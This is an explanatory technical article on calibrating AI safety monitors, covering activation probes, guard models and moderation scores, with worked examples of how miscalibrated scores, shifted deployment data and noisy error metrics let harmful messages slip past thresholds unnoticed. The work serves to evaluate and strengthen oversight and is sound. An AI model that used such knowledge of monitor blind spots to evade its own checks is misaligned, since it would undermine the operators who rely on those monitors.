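# Can a safety monitor's probability be reported as confidence? Calibration under misspecified models and changed deployment conditions

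## What does a monitor's probability claim?

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text) for harm. Companies that serve language models run monitors alongside them to catch hate speech, requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and other content their policies forbid. A monitor usually reduces each message to one number between 0 and 1. The operator uses that number to decide whether to block the message, send it to a further check or let it through.

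People often report a monitor's output as a probability. An output of 0.9 is naturally read to mean that nine in ten messages with that score are harmful. Statisticians call a monitor calibrated when that reading is correct. Whether it is correct depends on the monitor and the messages it receives, and a score between 0 and 1 does not necessarily match the frequency of harm.

Vendors differ in how much they claim for their scores. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models describes each category score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains that category of content. In *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, on Microsoft's help forum, an employee posting as navba-MSFT (2024) described the same scores in nearly the same words and added that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a "probability score"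 for the Gemini models that reflects the likelihood that a response belongs to a category of harm. In its sample output, a response scores 0.954 for dangerous content and is labeled HIGH. "Likelihood" is a stronger word than "confidence", but a reader still needs to know whether about 95 of every 100 responses with that score are dangerous.

### Where the number comes from

The cheapest monitor is a probe, a small classifier that takes as its input the activations of the model it monitors. The monitored model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost. Write z for the vector of activations, often an average over the tokens (the word fragments in which a language model handles text). A logistic probe first computes a score,

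s = w·z + b,

where the weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled examples. It then turns the score into a probability with the logistic sigmoid:

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Training finds the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used probes of this form to screen for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) kept the sigmoid, tried several more elaborate ways of computing s, and used the probes to screen for cyberattacks.

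Solving the sigmoid for s gives s = log(p / (1 − p)). The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a logistic monitor's score is the log-odds of harm. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a score of 2.2 to 0.9 (odds of nine to one), 4.6 to 0.99, and −4.6 to 0.01. Adding one to any score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Much of the machine-learning literature calls the curve that turns scores into probabilities the link function, although statistics texts use that name for its inverse. Developers choose the sigmoid before they see any data, and the true log-odds of harm need not be a weighted sum of activations.

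A guard model is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. It answers in words, so the number has to come from behind the answer. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two label tokens and renormalise. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and v the logit of "safe", then

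p = e^u / (e^u + e^v) = σ(u − v).

This is the sigmoid again, with the difference between the two logits as the log-odds. (Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because, in their view, one cannot simply read the scores of such services as probabilities.)

Renormalising over the two labels discards the probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose "unsafe" has a raw probability of 0.06 and "safe" has 0.02. The monitor outputs 0.75, although the model gave 92% of its probability to other tokens. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a family of guard models that answer "Yes" or "No", and its method reduces this loss a little. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens containing "yes" among the 20 most likely, does the same for "no", and normalises the two sums into a "probability of risk".

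An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model for a probability. Most work on this concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, but the method carries over to questions about harm. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts models for the probability that an answer is correct, on a scale of 0 to 1, 0% to 100%, or 0 to 10. The reply is a sequence of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%", not a numeric output, as *ConfTuner* (2025) points out, so there is no score or link function to inspect. An operator can also derive a probability from the same model's logits, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats as a separate method from asking for a written percentage. *DirEAG* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, advises treating a stated confidence as useful information but not, by default, as a calibrated probability.

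Some monitors fall in between. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary language models to judge whether a conversation could lead to significant harm, but the models often refused to answer. The researchers therefore supplied two ready-made continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converted the likelihoods the models assigned to them into a probability.

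### Calibration

Let X be a message and f(X) the probability that the monitor outputs for it. Let Y be 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it is not. The monitor is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every value p that it outputs. Among all the messages that get 0.9, nine in ten are harmful; among all those that get 0.01, one in a hundred is. Here is a calibrated monitor at work on 1,000 invented messages.

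| Monitor's probability | Messages | Harmful among them | Fraction harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 84 | 0.084 |

Calibration is a property of groups of messages. Of the 40 messages scored 0.90, any human reader might easily see that 36 are harmful and 4 are innocent. The monitor is still calibrated, because it gives all 40 the same probability and that probability matches the fraction that are harmful.

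The meaning of a monitor's probability also depends on what Y stands for. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues label whole exchanges between a user and an assistant, so even partway through a reply, their probe's output is an estimate about the entire exchange. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define Y as whether the response will turn out unsafe if the model continues from its present state. They estimate the target probability by letting the model finish the response 16 times and taking the fraction of endings that a judge model classifies as unsafe. A value of 0.25 after ten tokens therefore means that about a quarter of the possible endings are unsafe, though the ten tokens themselves may be innocuous. Two calibrated monitors can give the same text very different probabilities because they estimate different things.

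A second definition of calibration is also in use, but it is weaker for this purpose. Liu and colleagues, following common practice, check whether the predicted class is correct a fraction p of the time when it is predicted with confidence p. Under this definition, a prompt with a 0.1 probability of harm counts as a "safe" prediction with confidence 0.9, so it is grouped with prompts that have a 0.9 probability of harm, and errors can cancel. For example, a guard model might output 0.9 for 100 prompts, of which 80 are harmful, and 0.1 for another 100, of which none is. Its predictions are correct for 180 of the 200 prompts, or 90%, which matches its confidence of 0.9, yet both of its probabilities of harm are off by ten points. An operator who wants to know how often flagged messages are harmful needs the definition in terms of Y = 1.

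### Calibration is not discrimination

Discrimination is how well a monitor ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful message gets a higher number than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. The monitor in the table has an AUROC of about 0.93.

A monitor can be calibrated without ranking harmful messages above harmless ones, and vice versa. For example, exactly 8.4% of the messages are harmful, so a monitor that outputs 0.084 for every message is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for telling harmful messages from harmless ones because it gives them all the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

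A high AUROC is not evidence that a monitor's probabilities are right. If we multiply all the log-odds scores of the monitor in the table by three, 0.50 stays the same because its log-odds are zero, but 0.90 becomes 0.9986, 0.10 becomes 0.0014, and 0.01 becomes about one in a million. AUROC is still 0.93 because it depends only on the order of the messages, which no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change. But ten of the 100 messages that now have a probability of 0.0014 are harmful.

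### What operators do with the number

Most operators compare it with a threshold. If the number is a genuine probability, the costs of the two possible errors determine where the threshold should lie. Let C_false alarm be the cost of acting on a harmless message and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a message with probability p of harm, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm on average, and not acting costs p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false alarm, that is, when

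p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, the threshold for blocking a message is 1/100. The 800 messages at 0.01 in the table are exactly at this threshold. Blocking them all produces 792 false alarms, and letting them all through produces 8 misses, so the loss is 792 either way. For the 100 messages at 0.10, blocking gives a loss of 90 and letting them through gives a loss of 990, so blocking is better. Tripling the scores lowers their reported probability to 0.0014, so they go through. The loss is then 990 instead of 90, and the monitor gives the operator no sign of the error.

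At this ratio of losses, errors near 0.01 matter most. If a monitor outputs 0.97 where the true frequency is 0.90, the error changes no blocking decision. But if it outputs 0.005 where the true frequency is 0.02, it lets through 20 harmful messages in every 1,000, for a loss of 1,980, when blocking all 1,000 would have given a loss of 980. That gap of 0.015 would barely change a summary such as expected calibration error, which averages the gaps over the whole scale.

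Severity enters the rule through C_miss. The worse the harm, the lower the threshold should be, so using one threshold for mild and grave content treats a miss as equally bad in both cases. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. In its example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to be unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" might be more severe. Google's enterprise platform also offers a method that uses a separate severity score in addition to the probability.

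In practice, many thresholds are chosen without this rule. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that they "calibrated" a threshold, meaning that they adjusted it until the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Both procedures require only a good ranking and suitable data, not calibrated probabilities. They would pick out the same messages if all the scores were tripled before the threshold was chosen.

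Inferring costs from such thresholds would therefore be a mistake. The filter for Bangla-language prompts in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt when its logistic classifier outputs at least 0.43 for "unsafe". Under the cost rule, that threshold would imply that a miss is only 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. But *BanglaVeilGuard* chose it by balancing unsafe prompts caught against false positives on development data, which doesn't require any belief about their relative costs.

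The same filter sends a prompt to review if it has not already refused it and no class has a probability above 0.55. Monitors' probabilities are also commonly used this way, to decide which messages get a check that takes more compute. Kramár and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a probe clears messages below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Suppose an operator sets the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.95. In the table, 200 of the 1,000 messages go to the second check. After tripling, only the 60 at 0.50 do, and the ten harmful messages at 0.0014 are cleared without one. McKenzie and colleagues guard against this by sending on the messages closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5, citing imperfect probe calibration. They then average the probe's score with the language model's, which assumes that the two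 are on comparable scales.

A monitor's probabilities must be calibrated when they are used to report risk, because there is no threshold to tune. Adding up the probabilities in the table to estimate how much harmful traffic a service receives gives 84 messages, which is correct. After tripling the log-odds, the same sum gives about 70. A reviewer could also be told that a given message is "99.9% likely" to be harmful when the right figure is 90%.

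### Misspecification and three kinds of shift

A model is misspecified when no model in the family its developers are fitting can represent the true relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a message is harmful with probability 0.9 if it both mentions a dangerous chemical and asks for step-by-step instructions, and with probability 0.01 if it does only one of these or neither. A logistic model with one weight for each feature adds each feature's contribution to the log-odds. If it fits the three 0.01 cases exactly, both weights are zero, so it also outputs 0.01 when a message has both features. No choice of weights fits all four cases. A misspecified model can still be calibrated, as is the monitor that outputs 0.084 for every message, but more training data is not guaranteed to make its probabilities correct.

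Calibration also depends on the population of messages, which can change. In base-rate shift, the fraction of messages that are harmful changes, but the distribution of features within each class, harmful or harmless, stays the same. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained the probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and assumed that such prompts are a negligible fraction of real traffic. Under that assumption, a prompt whose features imply a 50% chance of harm in the training set is almost always harmless in deployment, and Bayes' rule gives the exact probability from the two base rates.

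In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of harm given the full input stays the same. Kramár and colleagues train most of their probes on short prompts and test them on very long ones, where a request for help with an attack may appear before, after or among whole repositories of code. The request is as harmful there as it was alone. A monitor that matched the true probability of harm for every input would stay calibrated under any such shift, but a misspecified monitor whose errors averaged out over short prompts may not.

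In concept shift, the probability of harm given the same input changes. For example, the written policy behind Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' training data restricts teaching the model a new cipher. If a developer adds that rule to an existing policy, prompts that teach a cipher change from harmless to harmful. A monitor that fitted the old policy perfectly is now wrong about all of them, and the developer can't detect the error from unlabelled traffic because the prompts themselves haven't changed.

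## How is calibration measured, and how much labelled data does it take?

To measure calibration, an operator samples traffic, has reviewers label each message harmful or harmless, and compares the labels with the monitor's probabilities. Meteorologists and medical statisticians developed most of the methods for this comparison, because they also publish probabilities that people act on.

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) ranks four standards of calibration from least to most strict. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate of the event. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. Moderate calibration is the definition given earlier in terms of Y = 1. Strong calibration requires the right probability for every combination of inputs, which *Calibration*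 (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes as a utopian goal. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* points out that a model that meets one standard also meets all the weaker ones.

### Mean calibration

To check mean calibration, we subtract the fraction of messages that are harmful from the monitor's average probability. In the earlier example, 84 of the 1,000 invented messages were harmful and the calibrated monitor's probabilities average 0.084, so it passes. If we triple its log-odds, the average falls to 0.070 and it fails by 1.4 percentage points. A monitor that outputs 0.084 for every message also passes.

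This crude check can matter more than a gain in ranking. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two cardiovascular risk models on two million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, NICE Framingham selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

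### Calibration intercept and slope

The statistician David Cox proposed a finer check in 1958. It fits a new logistic regression to the labelled sample, with the monitor's own log-odds score s as the only input:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b·s,

where q is the probability of harm. The fitted b is the calibration slope, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the monitor's probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. A slope above 1 means that they are too moderate. To get the calibration intercept, one fixes b at 1 and fits a alone. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that the monitor overestimates harm in general.

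The monitor with tripled log-odds has a slope of one third. Its intercept is about 0.98, so multiplying all its odds by about 2.7 would bring the average back to 0.084. Van Calster and colleagues give a medical example in which both numbers were off target. A logistic model of coronary artery disease was built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease, its slope was 0.63 and its intercept −1.04, so its odds were too high by a factor of about 2.8. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there.

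A monitor can have the ideal calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 while every probability it gives is wrong. Suppose it gives 100 messages a probability of 0.1, another 100 a probability of 0.5, and another 100 a probability of 0.9, and that 15, 40 and 95 of them are harmful. The intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, because the errors of 5, −10 and 5 points cancel in the regression. Minimising cross-entropy loss without a penalty on large weights also gives a logistic probe an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on its own training data, whatever its other errors. The check is therefore informative only on data that the developers did not train on.

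### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of harm against the stated probability. For a calibrated monitor, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. If the monitor outputs only four values, the plot needs four points. But most monitors output a different number for almost every message, so the usual method sorts the messages into bins by probability and plots one point for each bin. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two common choices, which are bins of equal width (such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2) and bins that each hold the same number of cases.

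The choice of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins. The three diagrams looked very different, and only one had a sharp spike near 0.25.

The CORP method lets the data choose the bins. It assumes that the true frequency of harm never falls as the monitor's probability rises. The algorithm sorts the messages by probability, starts with each in its own bin, and merges neighbouring bins whenever the one with higher probabilities has a lower frequency of harm. For example, five messages sorted from lowest to highest probability might have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means harmful. The algorithm merges the second and third messages into a bin with a frequency of 1/2. The fourth message's label is below 1/2, so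 it joins that bin and lowers the frequency to 1/3. The final curve has the values 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1. This procedure is isotonic regression, which can also be used to correct a miscalibrated monitor.

The diagram needs a band to show how much of the curve's deviation from the diagonal could be due to chance. CORP computes its consistency band by assuming that the monitor is calibrated, repeatedly simulating labels from the monitor's probabilities, and recording how far the resulting curves deviate from the diagonal. A curve inside the band gives no evidence of miscalibration, but with few labels the band may be wide enough to contain serious errors. Van Calster and colleagues advise against an older alternative, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts cases into groups and returns a p-value. The p-value does not show the size or direction of the error, and the test often fails to detect miscalibration.

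### Expected calibration error

Developers often want a single number, and in machine learning they mostly use expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose that bin k holds n_k of the n labelled messages, that their average stated probability is p_k, and that a fraction y_k of them are harmful. Then

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |y_k − p_k|,

where the sum runs over the bins. The monitor with tripled log-odds has an ECE of 2.2%. The 900 messages that it places near zero contribute 1.8 points, and the 40 at 0.9986 contribute the rest. An ECE of 2.2% sounds minor, yet this is the monitor that let ten harmful messages through.

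Averaging calibration error over all traffic hides errors in the alarms because alarms are rare. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 messages. It correctly gives 9,900 of them a probability near zero and gives the other 100 a probability of 0.9, but only 30 of those 100 are harmful. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, even though the probability it gives flagged messages is 60 percentage points too high. An operator can expose this error by reporting the calibration gap for flagged messages separately.

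Sampling noise has the opposite effect and raises ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor, whose probabilities are all near one half, is tested on 1,000 messages in 15 bins of equal count. Each bin holds about 67 messages, so the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.25/67), or about 0.061. The absolute value of a normally distributed error with mean zero averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.049, and the operator would report a calibration error of about 5% when the true error is zero. At a stated probability of 0.01, the noise in a bin of 67 is about one percentage point, which is as large as the probability itself.

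Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the cause "folding". Taking the absolute value makes errors in both directions positive, so they can't cancel. They measured the effect with a closely related index that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. A logistic model of death after a heart attack, fitted to 8,830 patients, had an average calibration error of 13.0 per thousand on samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand on samples of 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have shown about 12.0 per thousand on samples of 500.

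Folding distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. If an operator tests a monitor on 10,000 English prompts and 500 Bangla prompts, the ECE will tend to be higher for Bangla even if the monitor is equally well calibrated in both languages. The same distortion affects comparisons between rare and common categories of harm.

Wide bins can also make ECE too low. ECE averages the errors within each bin before taking the absolute value, so if a monitor overestimates harm in one half of a bin and underestimates it in the other, the errors cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, apart from sampling noise, a binned estimate can't exceed the true calibration error. For an image classifier that had already been recalibrated, the paper reports a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Using more bins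 reduces cancellation but increases noise, because each bin holds fewer labels.

ECE computed without bins has a different fault, which is that a tiny change in the monitor's outputs can change it drastically. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. Suppose half of all messages are harmful and a monitor outputs 0.5 for every message. Its ECE is 0. If a small update moves the harmful messages to 0.499 and the harmless ones to 0.501, the exact ECE jumps to about 0.5, because every message at 0.499 is harmful and none at 0.501 are. With bins, the result depends on whether a bin boundary lies between the two values.

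### ECE on the top label

Many published ECE figures use the weaker definition of calibration given earlier, which concerns confidence in the predicted label. They therefore group messages given a 0.1 probability of harm with those given 0.9. The guard model in the earlier example has two ten-point errors that cancel when grouped this way, so its top-label ECE is 0, while its ECE on the probability of harm is 10%.

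If the bins for "safe" and "unsafe" mirror each other, the top-label ECE cannot exceed the ECE of the probability of harm on the same data, because merging a bin with its mirror image can cancel errors but cannot create them. Cancellation is most likely when a monitor overestimates harm across the whole scale, since it is then overconfident when it predicts "unsafe" and underconfident when it predicts "safe". An operator whose monitor assumes too high a base rate of harm would see this pattern. A high top-label ECE therefore shows that some of the probabilities of harm are wrong, but a low one is only weak evidence that they are right.

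### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss are older measures that need no bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. Log loss is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train a logistic probe. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 lacks this property because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

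Suppose a group of messages all get probability p and a fraction q of them are harmful. Their average Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures calibration and is zero when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures refinement. It is small when the monitor sorts messages into groups that are nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless, and no change to p can reduce it. Log loss splits in the same way, with q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) as the calibration term and the entropy of q as the refinement term. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for any proper score.

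Here are the measures for the calibrated monitor, the version with tripled log-odds, and a monitor that outputs 0.084 for every message.

| Measure | Calibrated | Tripled | Constant 0.084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Average probability | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.33 | undefined |
| ECE | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0355 | 0.0370 | 0.0769 |
| Log loss | 0.132 | 0.244 | 0.288 |

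Tripling the log-odds raises the Brier score by only 4%, but it raises log loss by 85%. The difference comes from the 18 harmful messages whose probabilities end up near zero. Each adds at most 1 to the sum of Brier scores, but the eight that now have a probability of one in a million each add almost 14 to the sum of log losses. An operator who worries about harmful messages with tiny probabilities therefore learns more from log loss. However, log loss becomes infinite if a single harmful message has a probability of exactly zero.

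Neither total is a test of calibration, since the constant monitor is perfectly calibrated and has the worst scores in the table. To separate the two parts, Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrate the forecasts by isotonic regression and take the fall in the score as the calibration part. At Niamey, the European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of rain. The calibration part was 0.066, so recalibration would have brought the score down to 0.200. The forecasts did separate wet days from dry ones, and their stated probabilities were the problem. (The 0.200 is somewhat flattering, because it comes from fitting and scoring on the same 86 days.)

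### Better estimates of calibration error

One remedy for the noise in ECE is to subtract it. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from meteorology that uses squared gaps. From the squared gap in each bin, it subtracts

y_k(1 − y_k) / (n_k − 1),

which estimates how large the squared gap would be by chance. For the calibrated monitor near one half, the squared gap in a bin of 67 averages about 0.0037 and so does the correction. The plain estimate needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of bins, and the corrected one needs a number proportional to its square root. They prove this for squared error and offer only a heuristic version for ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that bins of equal count have less bias than bins of equal width. They recommend using as many as possible while the observed frequencies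 still rise from bin to bin.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues correct the absolute error directly. Their best method shrinks the whole estimated error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus noise would, on average, produce the observed error. For the heart-attack model, this cut the estimate from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand with 500 patients and from 4.4 to 3.9 with 32,000, so some bias remains in small samples. In simulations with miscalibrated models, the method sometimes overcorrected. They also warn against the usual bootstrap interval, which recomputes the error on resampled data, because it can never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

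*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures calibration error without bins. It computes the difference between label and probability for each message, then averages these differences over nearby probabilities, giving closer messages more weight. Small changes in the monitor then cause only small changes in the result. The result depends heavily on the width of the averaging window, which the method sets automatically. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the width is set equal to the resulting calibration error, using a simple computer search. If smooth ECE is small, small changes to the monitor's probabilities are enough to make them perfectly calibrated.

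The distance to the nearest calibrated predictor has been the theoretical standard for judging calibration measures since *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). It has several versions, which can disagree. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that the upper version can be as large as a multiple of the square root of the lower one, so when the lower distance is 0.0001, the upper can be as high as 0.04. A smoothed calibration error approximates the lower version. Estimating the distance itself can take far more data. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that the number of labels must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for a monitor that reads free text.

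A recent method from Berta and colleagues gives an estimate of calibration error that errs on the low side. They split the labelled data into five parts, fit a recalibration map on four, and evaluate it on the fifth, taking each part in turn. For each held-out message, they subtract the monitor's probability from the label, and reverse the sign if the map puts the true probability below the monitor's. The average of these values is the estimate, called V-ECE. If the map always correctly places the true probability above or below the monitor's, V-ECE equals the true calibration error on average, even if the map gets the size of the gap wrong. Where the map gets the direction wrong, the gap is subtracted instead of added, so a poor map can only lower the expected value.

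A test of these methods used the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers, with new labels drawn from a known calibration curve so that the true error was known. Most methods that fitted and evaluated a curve on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. The V-ECE variants overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the standard version typically recovered 84% of the true error. Ordinary ECE with equal-count bins was about as accurate overall, so the main advantage of V-ECE for a harm monitor is that it is more likely to underestimate the error than to overestimate it. An ECE of 5% may be pure noise, but a V-ECE of 5% on a large sample is good evidence of miscalibration. The classifiers in this test worked on tabular data and were mostly well calibrated, so the results may differ for monitors of text.

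V-ECE also splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence in the more likely label. A monitor that outputs 0.02 where the true frequency is 0.05 counts as overconfident, because it gives the safe label a probability of 0.98 when the true frequency of that label is 0.95. To find out whether the monitor understates harm, an operator has to check the sign of the gap between its output and the true frequency of Y = 1.

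In general, this kind of calibration error cannot be estimated without bias. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) gives confidence intervals for it, which become valid as the sample grows.

### How many labels?

The number depends on the claim. Suppose an operator wants to know how often messages scored near some value are harmful. If the true fraction is q, then n labelled messages determine it to within about 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), with 95% confidence. Setting this margin to one point gives

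n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / 0.01².

That is about 380 messages for a bin at 0.99, about 3,460 at 0.90 and about 9,600 at 0.50. The formula is rough at 0.99, because a sample of 380 contains only about four harmless messages. A margin of one point is also coarse at 0.99, since a bin at 0.98 has twice as many false alarms.

At a probability of 0.01, the same 380 labelled messages give a margin of 1 percentage point, so the interval runs from about 0 to 0.02. An operator whose threshold for blocking is 0.01 can't tell from that whether blocking these messages is worthwhile. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 labels.

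Operators often want to claim that the messages a monitor clears are almost never harmful. Suppose reviewers check n cleared messages and find none harmful. If a fraction r of all cleared messages were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so the operator can be 95% confident that the harmful fraction is below about 3/n. Claiming a rate of at most 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 reviews with no harmful messages. If reviewers find one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4,700 reviews in total.

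A monitor whose true rate is below the claimed limit can still easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of 3,000 clean reviews is only about 22%. At 0.01%, it is about 74%. An operator should therefore plan for more than 3,000 reviews unless the true rate is far below the limit.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for estimating a whole reliability curve. For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope. Finding 200 harmful messages takes a random sample of about 2,400 if 8.4% of messages are harmful, and about 200,000 if one in a thousand is.

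Choosing messages by their score reduces the number of labels needed. In the calibrated example, 4% of messages get 0.90, so collecting 3,460 of them from random traffic would mean labelling about 86,000 messages. The operator can instead draw 3,460 at random from the logged messages with that score and label only those. This gives the right proportion of harmful messages for the bin, but any average over all traffic then has to weight each bin by its share of traffic. Choosing messages by their label, such as testing on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, changes the proportion of harmful messages in each bin and therefore the measured calibration.

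These counts assume that the messages are independent and the labels correct. Four hundred rewordings of one attack contain much less information than four hundred separate attacks, and one user's long conversation may supply many near-copies. Labelling errors matter most when harm is rare. If reviewers mark one harmless message in 200 as harmful, 3,000 harmless messages will produce about 15 false positives, enough to reject a true claim that the rate of harm is at most 0.1%. A second review of every message marked harmful removes most of these false positives, but it doesn't catch harmful messages that the first reviewer marked harmless.

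## Why can a logistic monitor be overconfident even when its model is right?

A logistic probe can give probabilities that are too extreme even when the true log-odds of harm are exactly a weighted sum of its inputs. This happens because developers estimate the weights from a limited number of labelled examples. More labels reduce the error, but a probe on a language model's activations has thousands of weights and may need a lot of them.

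### What training guarantees

Suppose developers fit a logistic probe with d weights and an offset b to n labelled examples, with no penalty on large weights. Write s_i for the score of example i, p_i for its probability and y_i for its label. The cross-entropy loss, added up over the examples, is then

Σ [log(1 + e^(s_i)) − y_i·s_i].

A small increase in s_i changes the loss by p_i − y_i times that increase. Raising b raises every score equally, so at the minimum

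Σ (p_i − y_i) = 0.

Raising the weight on feature j raises each score in proportion to z_ij, the value of that feature for example i. So for every feature,

Σ (p_i − y_i)·z_ij = 0.

Statisticians call these the score equations, although "score" there means the slope of the log-likelihood and not the monitor's output.

The first equation means that the monitor's average probability on the training set equals the fraction of training examples that are harmful. The second gives a similar equality for each feature. For example, if a feature is 1 for prompts that name a chemical and 0 for all others, the average probability for the training prompts that name a chemical equals the fraction of them that are harmful.

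Training therefore sets d + 1 sums to zero, but none of them covers only the prompts that the probe scores at 0.9, so errors at different predicted probabilities can cancel. The equations also hold only for the training labels, so the sums need not be zero on new prompts. Some borderline prompts in the sample happened to be harmful and others harmless, and the weights fit those chance outcomes.

### Overconfidence grows with features per example

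*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) works out the direction and size of the resulting error. In its setting, each input is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. A logistic model with fixed true weights gives each input a probability, and a random draw with that probability decides the label. The paper then fits an unpenalised logistic regression, which has exactly the same form as the model that generated the labels.

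In this analysis, d and n grow together while the ratio d/n stays fixed. If the ratio is small enough, the fitted model is overconfident at every level above one half. Among inputs to which it assigns probability p, the fraction with label 1 is smaller than p. The gap is roughly d/n times a constant that depends on p and on the length of the true weight vector, so doubling the number of examples about halves it. Below one half, the model's probabilities are too low, so a monitor of this kind would understate the risk of the messages it considers safe.

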